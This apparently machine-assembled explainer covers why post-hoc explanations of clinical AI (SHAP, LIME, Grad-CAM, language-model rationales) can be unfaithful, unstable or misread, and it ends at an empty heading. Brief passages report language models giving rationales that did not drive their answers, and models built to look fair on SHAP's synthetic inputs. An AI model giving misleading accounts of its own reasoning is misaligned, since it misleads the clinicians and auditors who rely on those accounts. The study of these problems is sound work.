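# When explanations of clinical AI mislead: SHAP, LIME, attention maps and saliency maps

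## What post-hoc explanations are and how they can mislead

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction that a separate procedure computes after the model has been trained. In medicine it usually appears beside the prediction as a ranked list of patient features, a coloured overlay on a scan, highlighted words in a note, or a few sentences of text. It is meant to show a clinician why the model made that prediction for that patient. Researchers have found that such explanations can be inaccurate or unstable, and that even accurate ones are easy to misread.

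### What a clinical prediction model does

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient to estimate, usually as a probability, whether the patient has a condition now (diagnosis) or will develop it later (prognosis). Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, give the example of SCORE-2, which cardiologists use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from inputs such as age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol. The input can also be free text or an X-ray, which the model receives as a grid of pixel values. If the hospital needs a yes-or-no answer, someone chooses a threshold and the software reports whether the patient's estimate is above or below it. Developers fit the model to data from past patients whose outcomes they know, adjusting it so that its estimates agree with those outcomes. This process doesn't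 require the model to use causes of disease or anything a doctor would recognise as a sign of it.

A person can read some models directly and redo their calculations by hand. These include points scores, short decision trees and logistic regressions (which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results). Nobody can do that with a neural network of several million parameters, or with a model that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. For models like these, developers compute an explanation afterwards, most often a feature attribution, which gives each lab value, pixel or word a score meant to express how much it contributed to the prediction.

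The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known objection to post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read in the first place.

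Every post-hoc explanation seems to lose some information, and defenders of the practice concede this. But an explanation of a single prediction only has to describe how the model behaves for patients similar to this one, and the lost information may or may not matter there. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" also have to be verified. Researchers had long considered attention mechanisms (parts of a network that weight its inputs) inherently interpretable, until later tests cast doubt on this.

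### Three invented examples

Three made-up models, with made-up numbers, will make the rest easier to follow.

The ward model uses an inpatient's age and lab values to estimate the chance of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A nurse who opens the record sees "18%" with a bar chart under it. The chart starts from the ward average of 6% and shows that lactate adds 7 percentage points, creatinine 4 and age 3, while haemoglobin subtracts 2.

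The X-ray model estimates the probability that a chest radiograph shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The radiologist sees "91%" and a heatmap over the image, red at the top of the right lung and blue nearly everywhere else.

The notes model uses a discharge summary to estimate the chance that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The doctor sees the estimate of 34%, the highlighted phrases "lives alone" and "missed two appointments", and a sentence, written by a language model, that gives poor social support and heart failure as the reasons.

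### Where the methods came from, and who uses them

Three methods dominate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the first, LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of one case. The paper's first figure is a medical example in which a model predicts flu, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor decides whether to believe the result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the second, SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the gap between this patient's prediction and an average one among the inputs. The ward model's bars are in this style, which is why they add up exactly to 18%. Lundberg and Lee make nearly the same observation as Rudin, that the best explanation of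 a simple model is the model itself, but draw the opposite conclusion, that complex models need a simpler stand-in.

Grad-CAM produces heatmaps from the internal signals of an image network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016, formally published in 2017) using everyday photographs, such as pictures of cats and dogs, and radiologists later adopted it.

How often clinical AI papers include an explanation depends heavily on the field. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found explanations in 64 of 75 studies (85%) of intensive-care sepsis. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found them in 16 of 169 studies (9.5%) of kidney disease. The share was 29.5% for surgical risk models, according to *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*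 (2026), and 18.8% for brain-tumour scans, according to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*.

The choice of method is more predictable. SHAP is the most common method for tables of patient data, used in 26 of the 56 surgical studies that included an explanation. Grad-CAM is the most common for images, with 36 of the 76 uses recorded in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations with cardiovascular staff, attributes this concentration to popularity rather than any systematic comparison.

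Checking lags well behind use. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, collected 371 cancer-imaging studies that offered some kind of explanation. In 82.2% of them it was purely post-hoc, and only 5.7% relied on directly readable models alone. Nearly half (48%) reported no validation of the explanation whatever. Most of the rest asked experts or users for their opinion, and just ten studies relied on quantitative measures. (All these counts describe research papers. Only 45 of the 371 reported building the model into a decision support system, so the figures are a poor guide to what hospitals actually run.)

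### Terms

A local explanation concerns one prediction, like the ward model's bar chart for a particular patient. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across many patients, for example a ranking of inputs by their average contribution over a year of admissions. A global ranking can be a bad guide to an individual patient's prediction. Lactate may top the ranking but contribute almost nothing for a patient whose lactate is average.

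Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a human expert. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two should be kept separate because people can judge only plausibility by looking at an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They give the example of a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the odd highlights would alert them to wrong answers, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and suggest asking instead whether an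 explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

A clinician's trust in a model is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Reliance is the behaviour of taking the model's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that reliance doesn't always reflect trust, since people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

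Hospitals want clinicians to rely on a model appropriately, which means following it when it is better than their own judgment and not when it is worse. High trust and high reliance are therefore not good in themselves. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong or worse than one's own judgment, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that would have helped. A doctor who accepts everything from a model that is right nine times in ten may have excellent results, but she is only complying and will accept the wrong answers too. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that objectively measured appropriate reliance or its failures, but 20 of them tested novices, so it's unclear how much of the evidence applies to clinicians.

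### Four ways to be misled

An explanation can misrepresent how the model works, or a clinician can misinterpret or misuse it when making a decision. Four types of failure are worth distinguishing because a test that detects one will usually miss the others.

First, an explanation may misdescribe the model. Suppose the X-ray model has learned to detect chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports that real pneumothorax models have done this. A drain predicts the label well in the training images, but it is a shortcut, a cue that isn't a sign of the disease. Now suppose the heatmap highlights the top of the lung, where a radiologist would look for trapped air, but not the drain. The radiologist concludes that the model uses the right evidence. The next patient has an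 untreated pneumothorax and no drain, and the model gives a low score. A map that highlighted the drain would have looked wrong, but it would have been extremely useful because it would have revealed the shortcut. The review considers a plausible but unfaithful map more worrying than a faithful one that looks wrong, because nobody can tell by looking that the plausible map is unfaithful.

Written rationales have the same problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined whether the concepts that clinical language models cited in their explanations had driven their answers. This was true of 19.2% of the symptoms cited and 31.8% of the anatomical concepts, the highest share of any category. The models could reach the correct answer and still list reasons that had little to do with it.

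An explanation can also change when nothing relevant has changed. The ward team repeats the blood test after an hour. Lactate has risen from 3.1 to 3.2, well within measurement error, and the predicted risk is still 18%. But creatinine is now first in the explanation's list, and lactate has dropped to third. A doctor who had been looking for the cause of the high lactate starts worrying about the kidneys instead.

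When a small change in a patient's lab values produces a different explanation, the explanation may be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common working assumption that a model giving similar outputs for similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so its explanations should be similar too. But a complex model's behavior can change so much between similar inputs that both explanations are correct, each for its own exact set of lab values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, cite a mathematical result that attributions for single predictions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and add that an explanation gives its reader no way to check whether the model is simple enough. Either way, a reason that would have been different an hour earlier gives a doctor no basis for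 action. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are presumably the patients for whom a doctor most wants a reason.

Even a stable and faithful explanation can also mislead if the clinician reads it as a statement about the patient, or about what causes the disease. Carriero and colleagues simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease, so that they knew the true causes, and trained a model on 20,000 of them using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The model performed reasonably well, with an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it) of 0.80. SHAP ranked insulin first, although insulin has no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes causes both the kidney disease and the prescription,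 and the model had no record of diabetes, so insulin stood in for it. A doctor who took the chart as advice and stopped the insulin would harm the patient without preventing kidney disease.

The results for the other inputs were misleading too. Smoking ranked last, although it is a cause, because it acts through hypertension, which the model already had as an input. Higher age appeared to lower the risk because the data included only people already in hospital; in the general population, it raises the risk. These results still described the model correctly. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, says that an explanation of this kind "explains the model, not the world". Carriero and colleagues stress that readable models have the same problem, since people can misread the weights in an ordinary regression in the same way.

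Finally, a clinician may correctly understand a faithful explanation and still be persuaded by it to accept a wrong prediction. On a film taken with the patient lying down, a fold of skin can produce a line that looks much like the edge of a collapsed lung. Suppose the X-ray model reports a pneumothorax at 91%, and the heatmap marks this line, which did drive the score. The radiologist might have dismissed the line as a fold, but with the heatmap pointing to it, she sees an edge and agrees with the model. Testing the heatmap against the model would not reveal this problem.

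Explanations from language models can be more persuasive, because fluent reasons make a bad answer sound carefully considered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people found a model's explanation of itself persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

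## Deciding whether a clinical tool needs an explanation

Before choosing an explanation method, a developer or hospital has to decide what the explanation is for. An explanation has at least five possible uses, and a method that is good enough for one can be useless or harmful for another.

### Five uses and the evidence each needs

Developers use explanations to find faults in a model. Explanations can be less reliable for this use than for others, because a developer can check what they show. If the X-ray model's heatmap highlights a chest drain, she can erase the drain from the image and see whether the score falls. A method that is wrong most of the time could still be useful if it sometimes leads her to a real fault. Evidence for the method should show that developers find more faults with it than without it, preferably in models with deliberately planted faults.

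A clinician at the bedside has to decide whether to believe a prediction about one patient, usually within a minute and with no way to run experiments. An explanation helps her only if it makes wrong predictions easier to recognise. To show that it does, a study has to compare clinicians who see only the prediction with clinicians who also see the explanation, and include cases that the model gets wrong. Few developers do this. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, none of the kidney-disease studies that used SHAP, LIME or a similar method had comprehensively validated the explanations with clinicians.

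Patients tend to ask why they are at risk and what they can do about it. Carriero and colleagues point out that both questions are about causes. Software can easily find changes to the inputs that would lower a patient's SCORE-2 estimate, but making those changes in real life may not lower the patient's risk. Even when developers build causal knowledge into a model, the necessary assumptions typically hold for at most one variable, such as a treatment. So advice to patients has to be based on trials, or on observational studies designed to estimate causal effects.

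Some tools include an explanation because a law or a purchaser's policy requires one. Whoever is responsible for meeting that requirement should read its exact wording, since having to describe how a tool works doesn't always mean having to give a reason for each prediction.

Researchers, finally, use explanations to suggest hypotheses. An explanation can be unreliable and still do this well, because the next experiment tests the idea.

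### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against bedside explanations in a much-cited 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They think current methods can help people study a model's general behaviour but can't justify relying on a single prediction, because users often have only their intuition for judging whether the explanation makes sense.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes the underlying problem as an "interpretability gap". A heatmap marks an area of the image but doesn't show what about that area mattered. If the map is red at the top of the right lung, the X-ray model may have responded to the edge of a collapsed lung, to a rib or to the brightness of that corner. The radiologist has to decide which it was, and she will probably assume that the model responded to the same thing she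 would have.

Ghassemi and her co-authors want hospitals to rely on rigorous validation instead of explanations, "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". The validation should show that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

Doctors already use many drugs without knowing how they work. They gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone could explain its effect, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because they have to know enough about the machine to control the ways it can fail.

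Lithium is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas the X-ray model's accuracy depends on the local scanners and patients and on how soon doctors insert drains. One successful trial is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug. This is mainly a reason to repeat the validation at each site. An explanation would help only if it revealed that the model depended on these local conditions.

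In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that explanations can leave people worse off than an unexplained black box would. The clinician sees a simplified approximation of the model and gets what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she knows how the tool works.

They also doubt the common claim that explanations make it easier to hold someone accountable for a mistake. An investigator would be reading an approximation of the model that made the error, and many products combine several black boxes, each needing its own partial explanation. A rule that allowed only explainable models could also reduce accuracy, because it would exclude models too complex to approximate well. They expect the greatest loss with images and genetic sequences.

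They would rather regulators demand clinical trials for higher-risk devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and watch the output. A nurse could enter a normal lactate into the ward model and see how far the 18% falls. This queries the model itself rather than an approximation of it, but it can't show what would happen if she lowered the patient's lactate.

### The case for giving reasons

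Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can't replace trials, but see no need to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, they often fail, and the participants may not resemble the patients who later use the product. Developers could use explanations to find and discard clinically implausible models before running a trial. This is a good argument for giving explanations to developers, but it has little bearing on their use at the bedside.

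Their bedside argument depends on the type of data. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so she can't tell what the model made of a highlighted region. A glucose value or a body-mass index does mean something, and she may be able to judge whether it should have mattered. Suppose someone types the ward patient's lactate as 31 instead of 3.1. A huge lactate bar would alert the nurse at once. (So might a list of the input values next to the prediction, which is cheaper and can't be unfaithful.)

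Judging a model by whether its reasons look sensible is risky even with such data. The simulated kidney model of Carriero and colleagues treated higher age as protective. A reviewer who saw this might have rejected the model, although it predicted well for the hospital patients it was meant for.

Holm's argument concerns consent. Suppose an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment should work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together.

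*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable and no trend towards one. It counters the argument that valid consent requires an explanation by noting that patients already consent to treatment for diseases with no known cause, and nobody considers that consent invalid. It also observes that many arguments for explainability assume the model decides alone, when in practice a clinician weighs its output against everything else she knows.

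The woman in Holm's example surely deserves a reason, and she needs to know how women like her have fared after each operation. That information comes from outcome data, whereas a SHAP chart would show her which of her characteristics moved the ranking. The consent argument, even if it is right, therefore gives little support to the explanations currently available.

### What clinicians say they want

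Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They conclude that explanations matter most while clinicians are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less as they gain experience with it. Interviewees also expected explanations to be more useful to junior staff, and more useful for difficult diagnoses than for routine matters such as allocating beds.

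Six of the 14 interviewees indicated that they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would probably take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, since finding out what was wrong was the staff's job anyway. The interviewees were mostly untroubled when two methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert.

None of the 14 people interviewed had used an AI-driven tool at work, so the idea that explanations matter less with experience is partly a forecast. Every prediction they saw was correct, so we can't tell from the interviews whether explanations would have helped them catch a wrong one.

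In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 German cardiovascular professionals compared three explanations of one prediction of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked SHAP first, ahead of a table of input changes that would alter the prediction and a set of if-then rules. They liked the coloured bars, and many said that the reasons matched their own experience. An explanation can be plausible in this way without being faithful to the model. Seven were somewhat confused about the chart, for example about what a SHAP value was.

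Four could imagine showing it to patients, and one cardiologist said he would consider it when choosing drug doses. Using it that way is the same mistake that would lead a doctor to stop insulin in the kidney simulation. Clinicians' preference for an explanation is good evidence that they will read it, but not that they can use it safely.

### Models that people can read

Rudin recommends models that people can read directly over black boxes, with or without explanations. She argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful measurements, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth. Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results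 let her team correct the data, which improved performance much more. A doctor can also see what a readable model leaves out and adjust for it.

The standard medical example comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

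Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had made the same mistake about asthma but could be corrected by changing one weight.

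Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible readable model and data on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. The model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs and can be drawn as a heatmap. The pneumonia model had 46 single-input terms and ten pairs. These graphs are the model itself, so they are faithful to it by definition.

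The asthma pattern appeared again, as did similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-learning program had missed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk on the same work. The graphs also exposed quirks in the data. The heart-rate curve looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant "normal" or "not measured".

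An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The expert has to judge how high to draw the new curve, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The original curve is correct for predicting who will die under usual care, but dangerous for deciding who needs that care. Doctors noticed the problem because they could read the model and knew enough medicine to recognise the error.

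On this evidence readability cost almost nothing. Caruana and colleagues also tested the models on predicting readmission within 30 days, using a much larger dataset, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
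| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

These figures are from 2015, and the comparison includes no neural network. More recent evidence is thin and mixed. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from a transformer's internal representation of patients and translated them into ordinary clinical measurements. For heart disease, the translation reduced the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.72, but the dataset had only 303 patients, and the figures are for single rules rather than whole models. For a rare metabolic disease, rules learned directly from the measurements did better (0.99) than those from the transformer (0.86).

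The review of 34 publications makes a mathematical objection to Rudin. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. That is true, but a hospital chooses between the models its developers manage to build, and a readable one may perform best among those. For tables of patient data, anyone who proposes a black box should have to show that it is better than a readable model. The case for readable models is much weaker for scans, although Rudin thinks that developers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy.

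Babic and colleagues have doubts about explanations, but they would insist on a readable model if a hospital used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They think fairness in that case requires rules that people can inspect in advance, even if the predictions are somewhat less accurate.

### A decision procedure

1. Write down who will read the explanation and what they would do differently because of it. If nobody can say, leave it out and spend the effort on validating the model locally. Show the prediction with its uncertainty and the input values.
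2. If the inputs are a table of meaningful measurements, build a readable model as well and compare the two on the same held-out patients. Choose the readable one unless the black box is better by enough to change patients' care.
3. If only a black box is accurate enough, give post-hoc explanations to the developers first. Put them in front of clinicians only after they have passed tests against the model, and after clinicians have made better decisions with them than without them, including when the model was wrong.

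The ward model would probably end at step 2, since readable models do well on data like age and a few lab values. The X-ray model would go to step 3, and only its developers would use the heatmaps for now. The notes model's sentence about poor social support would raise a problem at step 1. A doctor who responds by arranging help at home is assuming that such help prevents readmissions, and only a study of home help can show whether it does.

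## Checking SHAP values on patient data

A team that has chosen a black-box model for tabular patient data will most likely explain it with SHAP. The bars on a SHAP chart add up to the difference between the model's output for one patient and its average output for a comparison group. Their sizes depend on which patients are in that group and on how the software handles features it treats as unknown, and the chart may not show either choice.

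### How a Shapley value is computed

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the patient's features as the players and the prediction as the payout. The rule needs a value function, v(S), which gives the amount any group S of players would earn without the others. For a prediction, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction for the background data, the reference patients against whom SHAP measures each feature's contribution. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the model's prediction for the patient.

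Now imagine revealing the patient's features one at a time. Each new feature moves the expected prediction up or down, and that movement is the feature's marginal contribution. It can depend on which features came earlier, so the rule averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when i comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two groups that contain one other feature.

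In any single order, the movements lead from the average prediction to the patient's prediction. Their averages therefore do the same:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = patient's prediction − average prediction

Shapley values are the only scores that add up in this way and also meet three other conditions, set out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). Features that contribute equally to every group get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two games. Lundberg and Lee made a similar uniqueness result their main argument for SHAP. But the scores are unique only after someone has chosen v, and most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so the software has to fill in values for them.

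### One patient, three charts

A hypothetical model predicts a risk of 0.10, plus 0.30 if creatinine is high. The hospital's data also include urea, which the model does not use. Both are blood markers of kidney function, and in these data urea is high exactly when creatinine is. Among the background patients, who come from the general wards, 20% have high creatinine, so the average prediction is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.16. A patient with high creatinine and high urea has a predicted risk of 0.40, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.24 among the features.

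One option is to fill in missing features with values from randomly chosen background patients, regardless of the known features. The expected prediction is 0.40 if only creatinine is known. It stays at 0.16 if only urea is known, because creatinine still comes from a random ward patient. Creatinine therefore contributes 0.24 whether it is added first or second, and urea contributes nothing.

The other option is to fill in the unknown values conditionally, using only background patients who share the known values. Everyone with high urea has high creatinine, so knowing urea alone now gives a prediction of 0.40. Whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.24, and the second gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.12.

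Now suppose the background patients come from intensive care, where 70% have high creatinine. The average prediction is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.31, which leaves only 0.09 to explain. With independent filling, SHAP assigns all of it to creatinine.

| Background patients | Missing features | Average prediction | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wards | Filled independently | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
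| General wards | Filled conditionally | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Intensive care | Filled independently | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |

The three charts differ even though each is calculated correctly for the same model and the same patient. A doctor might conclude from the second chart that the model had found two separate warning signs, or from the third that the kidneys hardly mattered. None of the charts shows that entering a normal creatinine value would lower the prediction by 0.30.

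A SHAP chart explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, but there may be no case with the average prediction, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) observe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In the example, every patient has a risk of 0.10 or 0.40, and nobody has the average risk of 0.16.

### What KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute

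A model with 20 features has about a million groups S, and Aas and colleagues consider exact calculation unmanageable beyond about ten features. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, uses only a sample of the groups. For each group, it builds composite patients with the real patient's values for the features in the group and background patients' values for the rest, then averages the model's predictions for them. It fits a weighted linear regression to these averages, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

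Trying more groups reduces the sampling error but doesn't change how KernelSHAP fills in missing features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so they then assume that features are independent. For the patient above, their definition gives 0.12 and 0.12, but their software would give 0.24 and 0.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed that TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, with no sampling error. For their dataset of kidney patients, they calculated that methods that work with any model would need almost two days of processor time.

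The values are exact only for the v that the software uses. In the 2019 version, TreeSHAP by default estimated conditional averages from the proportions of training patients who reached each branch of a tree. It also had an option for independent filling. Kumar and colleagues point out that the default method can't credit a feature that the model doesn't use, because the trees contain no information about it. The default would therefore give urea a value of zero, even though its developers described the method as conditional. Aas and colleagues tested TreeSHAP on dependent features and found that its estimates of the conditional values could be highly inaccurate. The software has also changed over time, so labelling a chart "TreeSHAP" isn't enough to identify the calculation.

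### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent filling. Their example, similar to the one above, has two features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. Conditional filling gives the second feature a score, although changing it never changes the output. They argue that a score should reflect what caused the program's output, and that anyone can set a program's inputs separately even if the corresponding facts about a patient always go together. They conclude that independent filling, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, is better than their conditional definition.

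Aas and colleagues disagree. Features in observational data are rarely independent, and they warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional values instead.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body-mass index wasn't an input, so independent filling gave it no credit, but conditional filling did, because body-mass index is correlated with the inputs. That credit would be misleading in an account of how the model works, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using permitted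 features as a stand-in for a forbidden one.

They also compared the two versions on two tasks. In the first, they took a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced the top ones with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the independent version. In the second, they used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version recovered more of the 40, but its advantage depended partly on the model, which had picked a few genes from each correlated group. A different type of regression, which spreads its weight across correlated genes, achieved much the same result without conditional filling.

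Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. That seems right for a clinical tool, since a clinician or developer who opens a SHAP chart wants to know what the model did with this patient's data. The dispute continues, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats the value function as often the most consequential choice in the method, and cites a catalogue of four different quantities that have all been called "Shapley value".

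Independent filling also has a serious weakness. When it treats only urea as known, it combines this patient's high urea with other people's creatinine, and 80% of the resulting composites have high urea and normal creatinine, a combination that no patient in the data has. This is harmless here because the model doesn't use urea. A model that used both would make arbitrary predictions for these composites, which are unlike any patient in its training data, and those predictions would affect the chart. Features calculated from other features cause the same problem. For example, a composite patient might have one person's height and weight and another person's body-mass index.

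People can also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers built models that discriminated against a protected group on realistic data but behaved differently on the composites that KernelSHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

Conditional filling avoids impossible patients, but it requires estimating how all the features depend on each other. A feature's score also changes with the number of near-duplicates it has in the table. Creatinine scores 0.24 when it is the only kidney marker and 0.12 when urea is included. Adding a third marker that tracked the other two perfectly would reduce its score to 0.08. Kumar and colleagues show that a duplicate can also change the score of an unrelated feature.

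Two papers from 2023 propose compromises. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* addresses the same question as Janzing and colleagues but restricts the calculation to realistic combinations of features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* splits each score into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the dependence between features. In the example, all of urea's 0.12 would come from dependence.

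### Two models with the same chart

Problems with SHAP values can arise even when features are uncorrelated. Suppose that 20% of background patients have high lactate and 20% have low blood pressure, independently of each other, so both ways of filling in omitted features give the same result. Model A predicts a risk of 0.10 and adds 0.30 if the patient has both. Model B starts at 0.04 and adds 0.18 for each.

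Two models can have identical SHAP charts for a patient but give different predictions if one input changes. Suppose Models A and B both predict 0.40 for a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure. Each model's average prediction is 0.112, and for both models SHAP assigns 0.144 to lactate and 0.144 to blood pressure. If the patient's blood pressure were normal and lactate were still high, Model A would predict 0.10 and Model B would predict 0.22.

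In Model A, the effect of one feature depends on another, and SHAP has split this interaction evenly between the two bars. Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets the same score, even when one value is far larger than the rest.

Lundberg and colleagues accept that a single number per feature mixes these effects. They propose a table of SHAP interaction values, with an entry for each feature alone and one for each pair. This table would distinguish Model A from Model B. But 20 features make 190 pairs, so it suits developers better than clinicians at the bedside.

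Günther and colleagues describe when the ordinary chart reliably shows how a model behaves. In an additive model like B, a feature's score depends only on that feature, so plotting the score against the feature's value shows exactly how the prediction responds to it. For other models, this is approximately true in any region where a feature's score hardly changes when the other features do. A developer can test this by varying the other inputs and checking whether the feature's score changes.

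### Why a SHAP value is not a treatment target

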